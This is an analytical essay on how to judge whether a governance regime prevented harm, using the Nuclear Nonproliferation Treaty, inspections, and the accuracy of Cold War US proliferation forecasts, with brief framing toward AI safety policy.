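# How to tell whether a governance regime prevented anything: evidence from nuclear nonproliferation and lessons for AI safety policy

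## What does it mean for a governance regime to have prevented something?

A governance regime is the set of treaties, laws, inspections, pledges and enforcement practices that govern one problem. Many regimes exist to prevent something, which makes them hard to judge. If the feared event never happens, the regime may have prevented it, or the event might not have happened even without the regime. The spread of nuclear weapons is the standard case. The same difficulty now arises for artificial intelligence, where governments and companies are adopting rules against harms that in many cases have not yet occurred.

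In March 1963, US President John F. Kennedy said that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Four had them at the time. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, may explain the gap between Kennedy's numbers and nine. But Kennedy may have guessed too high, or most states may have had reasons to go without the bomb that were unrelated to any treaty.

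### The Nonproliferation Treaty

The treaty is a bargain between unequal sides. Five states had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty lets them keep their weapons for now, but Article VI commits them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty offers them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. It entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

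Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections, mostly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Danny Bressler's 2021 article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how the inspections grew stricter. In 1991, after the Gulf War, coalition forces found that Iraq, a treaty member, had a covert weapons programme and a complete bomb design. The IAEA's board then committed the agency to checking for undeclared plants and stocks as well as verifying what states had declared. An Additional Protocol, approved in 1997, strengthened the system further in the countries that accept it. The agency still largely missed a site in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

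A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Only North Korea has done so. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) points out that some UN documents still describe North Korea's formal status as uncertain. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, have never joined.

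The treaty remains in force, but its members have failed to agree on a final document at three consecutive review conferences, which are held roughly every five years. The failures came in 2015, 2022 and 2026. A large part of the reason for the latest, at the conference that closed on 22 May 2026, was a dispute over a clause stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on naming Iran and Iran refused. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, said the treaty's legal obligations remain. Failed conferences are poor evidence on whether the treaty restrains anyone, because a single dispute can block a final document without changing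 any member's nuclear plans.

Iran's dispute with the inspectors is a more direct test. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement but put off reporting it to the UN Security Council, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the board. That same month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Inspectors cannot verify the state of the bombed sites. DW reports that they also could not locate much of Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent,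 a short technical step from weapons grade.

Iranian lawmakers have repeatedly threatened to leave the treaty. In late November 2026, the chairman of parliament's national security committee was still saying that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026), a dispatch in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta.

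### The missing half of the comparison

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the measure, everything else being as it was. The effect of a measure is the difference between two outcomes:

effect = actual outcome − counterfactual outcome

Suppose the outcome is the number of nuclear-armed states, which is currently nine. If there would have been 25 without the treaty, its effect is 16 fewer nuclear powers. If there would have been 12, the effect is three fewer, and if there would have been nine anyway, the effect is zero. Better information can settle the actual number, but analysts always have to estimate how many there would have been without the treaty. This estimate is called the baseline, and an analyst whose baseline is four states too high will overstate the treaty's effect by four states.

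Nobody can observe what countries would have done without the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Bressler describes the ideal experiment, which would compare each country's conduct in our history with its conduct in a second history where the treaty never existed. Since that is impossible, the next best experiment would be to assign treaty membership at random, so that the countries inside and outside would be alike on average. But governments choose whether to join, and their reasons are closely tied to whether they want nuclear weapons.

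The condition "everything else being as it was" is also somewhat loose. The IAEA dates from 1957, before the treaty, so a world without the treaty might still have had inspections of some other kind. The United States might also have put more pressure on its allies. Two analysts may agree on every historical fact and still estimate different effects, because one removes only the treaty and the other removes the whole regime.

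The actual outcome is not fully visible either. States hide weapons programmes, and historians disagree about when particular ones began and ended. Deterrence is even harder to document. If a government considers a secret programme, expects inspectors to find it and drops the idea, there may be no record. Bressler borrows the phrase "silent evidence" for this. A treaty that deterred many governments could therefore leave much the same records as one that deterred none.

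### What "it worked" can mean

People who call a regime successful may be making any of four claims, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The weakest standard is compliance, which means behaviour that matches a rule, whether or not the rule caused it. A country with no reactors, no dangerous neighbours and no money for a bomb complies with the Nonproliferation Treaty from the day it signs, without changing its behaviour. A treaty could therefore have a compliance rate close to 100 percent and still have changed nothing.

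A rule has changed behaviour if somebody acted differently because of it, but the change need not have helped. A government that responds to inspections by moving its enrichment work from a declared plant to a tunnel has changed its behaviour, but the danger may be as great as before.

A governance measure is effective to the extent that it changed the outcome it was meant to change. For the nonproliferation treaty, that outcome is the spread of nuclear weapons and ultimately the risk of nuclear war. A treaty can be effective even if some states cheat. Bressler names Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq as states that tried to, but still concludes that the treaty made it harder to build a bomb and easier to stop a state from building one. The treaty affected even a cheating state if having to hide its program slowed it down, or if inspections gave other governments grounds to act against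 it.

The last claim is that the measure was worth the burdens and risks it brought. Here these include the inspections, the sanctions that back them up and any risk that comes with sharing civilian nuclear technology. An effective regime may not have been worth them if a less burdensome one would have done as much. When the harm at stake is a nuclear war, even a very small effect may easily justify a regime. No causal study can settle the matter alone, because the answer also depends on how much weight people give to different harms.

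### Delay, and shifted odds

Whether an event counts as prevented depends on when one looks, so a claim of prevention needs a date. Suppose a state would have tested a bomb in 1985 without a treaty but tests one in 2006 instead. The treaty would look like a success between those years and a failure afterwards, although it delayed the test by 21 years in either case. A 2002 count of treaty members that had built and tested a weapon would have left out North Korea, which first tested one in 2006.

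Delay can still be very valuable, because governments fall and rivalries end, and sometimes an unrelated event makes the delay permanent. Bressler reports that arms control experts have concluded Iraq might have been less than a year from its first nuclear test in 1991, when the war over Kuwait interrupted its programme. If anything had slowed the programme by even twelve months in the 1980s, that delay could have determined whether Iraq tested a weapon before the war.

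A regime may also lower the chance of an event without anyone being able to identify a case it prevented. Suppose ten states each have a 30 percent chance of building a bomb, and a treaty cuts that chance to 10 percent. On average, one state builds a bomb instead of three, so the treaty prevents two. If exactly one state does build a bomb, most of the other nine would have abstained anyway, and an observer cannot tell from the count which ones the treaty stopped. The observer may therefore have good reason to believe that the treaty lowered the odds, but not that it stopped a particular country. Nor does the one state that built a bomb show that the treaty had no effect. Claims about a particular country require evidence from that country's own decisions.

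### Who joins, and why

How large the treaty's effect was depends on what kinds of states signed it. Bressler sketches three.

Some states that join the treaty have never wanted nuclear weapons, so it does not restrain them. They join gladly because membership gives them access to civilian technology, spares them the disapproval of other governments, and requires them to give up nothing they wanted.

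Other members were planning to pursue a bomb when they signed. They joined reluctantly, because their allies pressed them to, because they wanted civilian nuclear technology, or because they feared becoming pariahs. They then gave up their plans because inspectors were watching their facilities and other governments might respond to a violation with sanctions or force.

In a third group of states, an earlier government ratified the treaty, but later leaders want nuclear weapons and regret that their country joined. They can legally withdraw, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plan to every government able to stop it.

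Iran may be an example of that last situation, though its present leaders' intentions are disputed. It ratified the treaty in 1970, under a monarchy that fell in 1979. Analysts who spoke to DW explained its continued membership much as Bressler's sketch would predict. They said withdrawal would look like a decision to seek the bomb, or at least to keep that option open, and the three months' notice would give Israel and the United States time to respond. Yet Iran has stayed a member while keeping inspectors away from the bombed sites, and one of the analysts thought this ambiguity served Tehran better than leaving would. The restraint Bressler describes works through inspection, so an earlier signature constrains a state much less if it can remain a member without being inspected.

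Nobody can easily sort the members into these groups, because a tempted state has good reason to pose as an uninterested one, and an innocent state may be suspected for decades. A state's group can also depend on what its neighbours do. A country may have no interest in nuclear weapons because its neighbours have none, and without the treaty it could have changed its mind if a neighbour had built a bomb. If so, the treaty also affected states that seem never to have needed restraining, and counting only the tempted ones would understate its effect.

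### Three usual comparisons

Since the counterfactual is out of reach, people put something observable in its place.

One substitute is the period before the measure. Five states carried out a first nuclear test in the 23 years from 1945 to 1968, and only three in the 58 years since: India, Pakistan and North Korea. But much else changed over the same years, from alliances to the penalties for getting caught, so the dates alone are not enough to separate the treaty's effect from that of the other changes.

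Another approach is to compare members with non-members. Of the four states that have never joined, three have nuclear weapons. Of the more than 180 that joined as states without them, only North Korea has gone on to build one. This large difference is misleading because of a selection effect, in which the states that join are those already inclined to comply. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out at least partly because they wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons.

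The puzzle of 1963 rests on comparing a forecast with the outcome, but a forecast that was too high from the start leaves the same gap as a treaty that worked. This is a particular concern with nuclear forecasts. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, examined a later wave of predictions, in which experts and officials foresaw a chain of new nuclear states after a bad decade for the treaty. Potter found that many of these predictions relied on assumptions that had little basis in research on why states had given up the bomb.

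## Why did early forecasts predict so many nuclear powers?

From the late 1950s onwards, US intelligence agencies, research groups and independent writers tried to predict which countries would build the bomb next. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed six decades of these efforts and found that most forecasters, like Kennedy, had expected far more nuclear states than emerged. Independent experts overestimated the number by more than the intelligence agencies did.

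The table compares six forecasts with the outcomes. Most details come from Yusuf and two guides to the declassified documents: Lavoy's *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) and the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). Robert McNamara was Kennedy's defence secretary, Leonard Beaton was a British scholar, and the National Planning Association was a private American research group.

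| Forecast | What the forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence estimate, June 1957 | Up to ten countries had the potential to make weapons, and an "increasing number" would have them within ten years | France, China and Israel had acquired them by mid-1967 |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries could make two to four plutonium weapons within five years | Two of the twelve, France and China, had tested by 1965 |
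| McNamara, February 1963 | Eight more countries might acquire weapons by 1973 | China and Israel did |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 15, 20 or 25 countries might have weapons in the 1970s | Six had them in 1975, or seven counting India |
| Beaton, 1966 | Eight more countries could acquire weapons between 1975 and 1985, and there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995 | About eight countries had them in 1995 |
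| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives | Pakistan and South Africa did, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons |

Two of these outcomes depend on judgement. Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal, so the date used here comes from the historian Avner Cohen, who concluded that it had an operational weapon by May 1967. India tested a device in May 1974 but called it a peaceful explosion, and took many more years to turn it into a usable weapon.

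Most of the forecasters wrote only about what countries could or might do. The 1957 analysts predicted outright that the number of nuclear powers would grow, and they were right. They were less accurate about individual countries, giving Japan, for example, an even chance of building a bomb.

### The estimate of June 1963

On 28 June 1963, three months after Kennedy's warning, the US intelligence agencies finished a secret study of the same question, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). It was a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement for the president and senior officials, and is usually called NIE 4-63. The CIA released it again in 2026 with fewer deletions. An earlier release had withheld the review of Israel, parts of which are still blacked out.

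The analysts concluded that eight countries besides France had the physical and financial resources to develop nuclear weapons and delivery systems within ten years. They then considered each country's intentions separately.

| Country | Time needed to test a first device | Analysts' judgement in 1963 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Early 1964 at best, more likely late 1964 or beyond | Programme already under way | Tested in October 1964 |
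| Israel | 2–3 years after a decision | Would probably try, unless outside pressure deterred it | Had a weapon by May 1967 |
| India | 4–5 years | Unlikely while Nehru remained prime minister | Tested a device in May 1974 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Uncertain | Built none |
| Canada | 1–2 years | Unlikely | Built none |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | Peaceful work only for the next few years; too little information to be confident beyond that | Built none |
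| Italy | 5–6 years | Highly unlikely | Built none |
| Japan | 5–6 years | Unlikely within the decade | Built none |

Overall, the analysts forecast that "there will not be widespread proliferation" over the next ten years. At the end of that period, two of the eight countries had weapons, the same two the analysts had singled out. India's test came 11 months later.

In India's case, for example, the analysts judged the country's ability to build a bomb separately from its intention to do so. India had a 40-megawatt reactor that could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water on condition that it was used peacefully, but India would soon produce enough of its own to replace it. The analysts calculated that India could free itself of this condition in about two years and test a device two or three years after that. They also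 noted that the 1962 border war with China had alarmed most Indians. Even so, they thought India would probably not start a weapons programme just because China had tested a bomb. They expected it to develop its civilian programme to the point where a crash weapons effort could succeed quickly.

The reassuring ten-year forecast in NIE 4-63 depended on countries' restraint. The estimate said that only time and "self-imposed restraints" kept these countries, apart from China and Israel, from building a bomb. The restraints were opposition at home or abroad, the cost, and the lack of any strong reason to go ahead. NIE 4-63 warned that the number of nuclear powers could later rise rapidly if those restraints gave way, because more and more countries would be able to build a weapon easily.

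### How a list of the able became a prediction

McNamara's memorandum of February 1963 also separated ability from desire. Lavoy reproduces a table from it that lists how many years each country would need before a first test and, separately, its motivation to acquire nuclear arms. McNamara rated motivation "high" only for China and for France, which already had the bomb. He rated it "moderate to high" for Israel, "moderate" for West Germany, "very low" for Canada and "very low but depends on China" for Japan.

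The memorandum nevertheless became known for the claim that eight new states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Lavoy and Yusuf both list the eight as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. That list does not match the table, which omits South Africa and gives the timing for Australia as "unclear". Apart from France, the table has eight countries less than ten years from a first test. They are the same eight as in NIE 4-63, and include Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa. Whichever list McNamara intended, it included countries he thought had little wish for a bomb.

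Kennedy's figure of 15 to 25 nuclear powers was larger still. According to Lavoy, he based it on McNamara's memorandum. If so, he must have included countries whose motivation McNamara rated low, such as Belgium, Norway and Brazil, because the four existing nuclear powers and the eight able countries make only 12. Adding every country in the table gives 22, but that includes three Soviet allies that Moscow would not allow to have the bomb. Kennedy may not have derived his figure from the memorandum at all. Yusuf notes that in a debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960, more than two years before the memorandum, Kennedy had already spoken of China and 10 to 20 other nations becoming nuclear powers.

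Government analysts distinguished between countries that could build nuclear weapons and countries that would, although public discussion lost this distinction. In an earlier estimate, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961), which the State Department later published, they had sorted countries into likely and unlikely candidates and warned that a review of capabilities "does not answer the question whether they will actually do so".

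Some later scholars have also confused the number of countries that could build a bomb with the number expected to build one. Yusuf writes that the intelligence agencies repeated McNamara's forecast in NIE 4-63. Lavoy, who had a copy with the country names blacked out, presumed that its eight countries were the same eight McNamara had listed. The fuller text shows that the agencies agreed with McNamara about how many countries could build a bomb but expected very few of them to do it.

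### How often the analysts were right

The political scientist Nicholas Miller measured how accurate the secret US forecasts were in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021). He took the estimates issued between 1957 and 1966 and picked out their judgements about whether particular countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would later do so.

The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* explains how Miller scored the forecasts. Each judgement received a probability. It counted as correct if the analysts had put the odds above 50 percent and the event happened within the forecast period, usually ten years, or if they had put the odds below 50 percent and it did not happen. Miller excluded 54 judgements that used words such as "could", "might" or "possibly", because no outcome could have proved them wrong, which left 199. To check what each country did, Miller used an existing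 dataset of nuclear pursuit, meaning active programmes to build weapons. A prediction that a country would pursue nuclear weapons could therefore count as correct even if the country never acquired one.

Close to 80 percent of the 199 judgements were correct, but accuracy rose sharply after 1958. It was 38.9 percent in 1957 and 56 percent in 1958, then 91.7 percent in 1960, 81.3 percent in 1961 and 85.2 percent in 1963.

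Most of the early mistakes were false positives, in which analysts expected a country to seek the bomb and it did not. The 1957 and 1958 estimates contain 43 testable judgements. The analysts attributed nuclear ambitions to a country in 32 of them and were wrong 18 times. They expected restraint in the other 11 and were wrong four times. Overall, they were right in 21 of the 43 cases, fewer than the 25 they would have got right by predicting restraint every time.

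From 1960 to 1966 the analysts attributed nuclear ambitions to a country much less often, in 51 of 156 judgements, and only eight of those were wrong. They now erred more often in the other direction, expecting restraint in 13 cases where the country went ahead.

The analysts also became much better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave more closely matched how often the events happened. In 1957 and 1958, events they considered 75 percent likely happened 35 percent of the time, and events they treated as certain happened 43 percent of the time. In the 1960s, the figures were 76 and 94 percent.

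Miller attributes the improvement to learning. In October 1958 the board that oversaw the estimates reviewed that year's work and complained of poor information, especially about French plans. The State Department then asked its embassies for more reporting on the politics of nuclear weapons. If this reporting improved the estimates, accuracy should have risen most for the countries singled out in 1958 as intelligence targets. For those countries, the probability of a correct judgement rose by about 70 percentage points, after allowing for features such as alliances and recent disputes. For the others it rose by about 14 points, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

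Miller tested several rival explanations:

- **Presidential attention.** Kennedy cared more about the spread of nuclear weapons than Eisenhower had, but accuracy had already jumped in 1960, before Kennedy took office.
- **New agreements.** The first important treaty of the period, the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, came three years after the jump.
- **New people.** Five of the 13 members of the board responsible for the estimates left between 1957 and 1958. The number of original members did not change between 1958 and 1960, when accuracy rose most.
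- **Spy satellites.** The Corona satellites began flying in 1959, but they concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel. Much of the improvement came on European allies and Japan.
- **Vaguer language.** Analysts could have raised their score by committing themselves less often. In fact the share of untestable judgements was slightly higher in the 1950s.

Analysts wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each in the 1950s, but judged the same seven countries much more accurately in the 1960s. An easier set of countries therefore does not explain the improvement either. The improvement lasted, and 89 percent of the judgements in a 1974 estimate were correct.

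The evidence for learning is good, but the 199 judgements come from just seven estimates, only two of them from before the improvement, and the same countries recur throughout. If the analysts changed their general view of how attractive the bomb was, dozens of judgements would have shifted together. Still, Miller's results make it hard to blame US intelligence for the public alarm of 1963, because the agencies had largely stopped making the mistake by then.

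### Why the numbers ran high

The most common error was to assume that countries able to build a bomb would want one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. The National Planning Association based its list of 12 countries on measures of technology and industry. Yusuf considers this emphasis on technology a main reason the early forecasts were too high, and Miller's false positives support that view. The seven countries that analysts repeatedly misjudged in the 1950s were all industrial democracies with the means to pursue a bomb, and none built one.

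Forecasters should have learned from Canada that a country able to build nuclear weapons might choose not to. Canada had worked with the United States and Britain on nuclear energy during the Second World War, and by 1963 it could have built a weapon sooner than any other non-nuclear country, but every Canadian party opposed doing so. In a 1962 book, Beaton and John Maddox cited Canada, India, Sweden and Israel as countries that could build nuclear weapons and had chosen not to. They argued that the right incentives could keep other countries from building them too. They were wrong about Israel, and four years later Beaton had become one of the most pessimistic forecasters of the Cold War.

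Ability was also much easier to observe than intention. Reactors and uranium purchases leave traces, but the early stages of a plutonium programme look much the same whether the purpose is electricity or bombs. A government may not even have decided yet. The intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson, whom Miller quotes, observed that for years not even India's own government could have said whether India would build nuclear weapons. An analyst who judges by ability in such a case is using the best evidence available, but will count every country that is keeping its options open as a future nuclear power.

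Civilian nuclear power may even hinder a weapons programme. In a separate article, Miller argues that nuclear energy gives a state more technical capacity but also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and international penalties more damaging. A forecaster who treats each new power reactor as a step towards the bomb would miss these effects.

Forecasters also expected that one country's bomb would lead others to build their own. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt mapped out possible chains, one of which began with India, Pakistan and Iran, ran through the Arab states and Israel, and might reach Brazil and Argentina. When forecasters assume that each country will react to the one before it, one mistake early in the chain produces several more.

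Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, traces the habit of predicting many nuclear powers to the word "proliferation". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in 1961, borrowing it from biology, where it describes cells multiplying by division. Pelopidas argues that the metaphor makes the spread of weapons seem automatic and leaves no room for political choice. It also leads experts to remember the countries that unexpectedly built a bomb and forget the larger number that unexpectedly did not.

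The point about memory is persuasive, but the "proliferation" metaphor cannot explain much of why early forecasts were too high. Analysts made their worst errors in 1957 and 1958, when they wrote of "fourth countries" and Wohlstetter had not yet introduced the term. In 1963 they used "proliferation" in the title of NIE 4-63 but forecast little of it, and they doubted that a Chinese test would push India or Japan to build a bomb.

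The fear of chain reactions also had some basis. In another article, Miller argues that scholars have gone too far in dismissing it. Only India acquired an arsenal in response to China's test, but Miller attributes this in significant part to American efforts to stop other countries from doing the same.

Some forecasters underestimated how hard it is to build nuclear weapons. McNamara told Kennedy that the cost of acquiring them might fall to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time, which would bring them within reach of many more countries. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that the main obstacle is often management. In his account, programmes begun since about 1970 have taken much longer than the early ones, and many have failed. Leaders of states with weak institutions tend to interfere with their scientists and engineers,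 who then lose the independence and professional commitment that such a large project needs.

This argument best explains the later forecasts, which concentrated on developing countries such as Libya. It explains little of the overshoot before 1966, since Canada and Italy, for example, never decided to build a bomb. The intelligence agencies also took the work involved into account. In NIE 4-63 they estimated that a minimal programme would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, but noted that France had already spent about $2.5 billion on its whole nuclear effort. Their timetable for China was nearly correct.

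Finally, some of the best-known forecasts were also arguments for a policy. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the spread of nuclear weapons as one of Kennedy's central reasons for seeking a ban on nuclear tests. He gave his warning of March 1963 while he was campaigning for the ban, when the military chiefs were sceptical and he would need the Senate's consent. McNamara's memorandum was titled "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement", so it was partly a conditional forecast, meaning one of what would happen with or without a given policy. Such a warning is supposed to turn out wrong if people act on it, although whether the low number of nuclear powers is evidence that the policies worked is a separate question.

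None of this shows that Kennedy exaggerated on purpose. He spoke of a "possibility", and he had named similar numbers before he was president. Yusuf found no sign that the agencies adjusted their estimates to please an administration. Secrecy probably did more to make people remember the large numbers. Newspapers reported Kennedy's warning within days, while the CIA kept the more cautious estimate of June 1963 classified for decades.

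### Programmes that forecasters missed

The same analysts who expected too many countries to want a bomb often underestimated the progress of those determined to build one. In 1948 US intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. Analysts repeated those dates in an August 1949 report, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

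When the 1957 estimate appeared, analysts did not know that France had already made the basic decisions on its weapons programme. The estimate also placed China among the countries least likely to build a bomb soon. By 1962, analysts thought the loss of Soviet help might delay a Chinese test by several years beyond 1963. Yusuf's conclusion that US intelligence completely missed China's progress is too harsh, because NIE 4-63 came close to predicting the date of the test. But analysts wrongly expected a plutonium device, and China used enriched uranium.

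US intelligence had more difficulty with Israel. In January 1961 a committee of US intelligence officials completed an inquiry into why the agencies had been so slow to detect the Israeli programme. The 1963 analysts were right about Israel, but in December 1964 the CIA reported that Israel had "probably decided to not build nuclear weapons". By Cohen's dating, Israel had a nuclear weapon less than two and a half years later.

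A forecast can be too early if judged by when a country tested a nuclear device, but too late if judged by when it began pursuing one. Days after China's test in October 1964, analysts put the chances at better than even that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. The National Security Archive treats this as premature, since India took almost ten years to decide to build and test a device. But Lavoy writes that by 1964 India had been running a covert bomb programme for about a decade, which would make the forecast late.

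Underestimates became the usual error in later decades. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority in 2018, compared Cold War estimates by American, British, West German and East German intelligence with what the countries they assessed were actually doing. The American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, but since the 1960s the agencies he studied have underestimated a country's nuclear progress ten times as often as they have exaggerated it. He also found that estimates tended to be more accurate where international inspections were stricter, because even routine checks on declared sites make secret work harder to hide.

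North Korea, the most recent country to build a bomb, appears on none of the lists behind the first table in this section. In 1966 analysts correctly named South Africa as one of the countries most likely to want nuclear weapons, but they thought it would need substantial outside help to build them. It went on to build six. When President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that South Africa had dismantled them all, US intelligence officials doubted him, and according to Pelopidas they remained suspicious long after international inspectors had finished their work.

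## Does a failed forecast show that the regime worked?

Many people count the small number of nuclear powers as a success for the nonproliferation regime, because so many experts had expected more. Their argument has four steps:

1. In the early 1960s, well-informed people expected 15 or more nuclear powers within a decade or two.
2. Governments then built a regime, with a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1968, and tighter inspections and export limits later.
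3. Only a few more states acquired nuclear weapons.
4. Therefore the regime prevented the rest.

Lavoy reasons this way when he writes that nonproliferation became a top US priority under President Lyndon Johnson and that "as a result" the spread of nuclear weapons slowed considerably. The first three steps are broadly true, although Kennedy spoke only of a possibility. The fourth follows only if the forecast can serve as a baseline, meaning that there would have been as many nuclear powers as predicted without the regime.

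### What makes a forecast usable as a baseline

A usable forecast has to describe a world without the policy. A forecaster who already expects a treaty, or expects diplomats to put pressure on wavering governments, will predict fewer nuclear powers. Comparing that lower number with the outcome misses part of the policy's effect. McNamara's memorandum of February 1963 has this problem. According to Burr and Montford, he doubted that every country able to build a bomb would do so within ten years, partly because he thought other governments would press them not to. Forecasters rarely state such assumptions, but the CIA's *Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities of Free World Countries* (1961) specified that it assumed outside help would stay at its existing level.

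The forecasters also need a good record on comparable questions, preferably ones that the measure could not have affected. Someone who can predict when the Soviet Union will test weapons may still misjudge whether Sweden wants a bomb.

Finally, the forecast has to come before the measure, because later forecasters have already seen some of its effects. Later forecasts can still help to show whether forecasters tend to be alarmist. If people who knew about the treaty also predicted too many nuclear powers, leaving out the treaty can't explain their error. *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, a CIA study written after the treaty took effect, has a chapter headed "Further proliferation seems inevitable". In a dissent within a joint estimate from the CIA (1974), the heads of Air Force and Navy intelligence saw a strong chance that Japan's leaders would conclude they needed nuclear weapons, perhaps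 in the early 1980s. Japan never built any. These forecasters may have underrated the treaty, or later measures may have prevented what they predicted, but a tendency to be alarmist is at least as likely an explanation.

Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states came before the treaties. But he did not say which policies it assumed, and he had no checkable track record on similar questions.

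### Warnings that defeat themselves

A forecast is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Supporters of the regime can reasonably claim that this happened in the 1960s. After China's first test in October 1964, President Johnson asked the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, led by former deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric, how to prevent the further spread of nuclear weapons. The committee reported in January 1965. Its members thought that if India or Japan decided to build nuclear weapons, countries such as Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably do the same, and that Germany and other European countries could not then be expected to hold back. They warned that unless governments took energetic steps, the number of countries with weapons programmes would grow faster and faster, possibly starting within months.

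The committee recommended a nonproliferation treaty, a comprehensive test ban, and nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa. It also wanted economic penalties strong enough to reverse a country's decision to build a bomb. Some of these measures soon followed. Latin American states signed a treaty in 1967 creating a nuclear-free zone, and the Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature a year later.

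The committee's warning described what would happen if the United States did not do more, as a baseline should. But its members were also arguing for a policy, and they gave no probabilities. India exploded a device in 1974, and of the countries the committee had named, only Pakistan followed with a bomb, though Israel already had one. The regime existed by 1974, so the absence of a chain reaction could mean either that the policy had worked or that the committee had been wrong about how countries would react.

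Showing that a forecast defeated itself requires evidence that the warning led to the policy and that the policy changed what some government did. There is good evidence that fear of proliferation drove US policy, especially Kennedy's pursuit of a test ban. But the argument can't assume that this policy stopped anyone, because that is what it is supposed to prove.

In his memorandum, McNamara came closer to explicitly comparing the world with and without a test ban. He thought that few countries would forgo nuclear weapons without a ban, but that a ban would not be enough by itself. Lavoy takes this to mean the partial ban, but Burr and Montford describe it as a judgement about a comprehensive one, which the United States was still trying to negotiate that February. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union instead agreed to a treaty that allowed underground tests. Governments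 did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

If Burr and Montford are right, McNamara was mistaken, because the number of nuclear powers stayed small without the ban he thought necessary. Either other policies kept the number small, or fewer countries wanted a bomb than he feared. Analysts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency expected less of a test ban than McNamara did. They wrote in the same month that a ban would not be much of an obstacle to proliferation in itself, but would improve the chances of agreeing on other measures that might hinder it more.

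NIE 4-63, the intelligence estimate of June 1963, contains the most useful conditional judgements. In it, the CIA and its partner agencies considered a "nondiffusion agreement" much like the later Nonproliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers would not hand over weapons and other members would not make or acquire them. They expected China to refuse to sign and doubted that France or Israel would sign. China and France did stay out of the treaty until 1992, and Israel has never joined. The analysts still thought the agreement would hold back some countries that did not sign it, by creating a political and psychological barrier to starting a weapons programme and by strengthening existing opponents of the bomb.

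They also thought Sweden's choice would probably depend largely on how far nuclear weapons spread and what that meant for Swedish neutrality. If the spread continued and disarmament talks made no progress, they expected the Swedish government to come under growing pressure at home to decide. By this reasoning, an agreement that stopped one country could also influence Sweden, so counting only the countries it restrained directly would understate its effect. These judgements deserve some weight because analysts with a good record made them before either treaty existed. But the analysts did not estimate how many countries an agreement would stop, and they expected little proliferation in the next ten years in any case.

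### Restraint that analysts already expected

In NIE 4-63, US intelligence agencies already expected Canada, Italy, Japan and, at least for a few years, West Germany to abstain from nuclear weapons. This is the best evidence against the argument from failed forecasts. US intelligence forecasts had become much more accurate by 1960, three years before the test ban and eight before the Nonproliferation Treaty. When NIE 4-63 was written, the test ban was less than six weeks away, but the analysts could not know that negotiators would succeed, and they treated both kinds of agreement as hypothetical.

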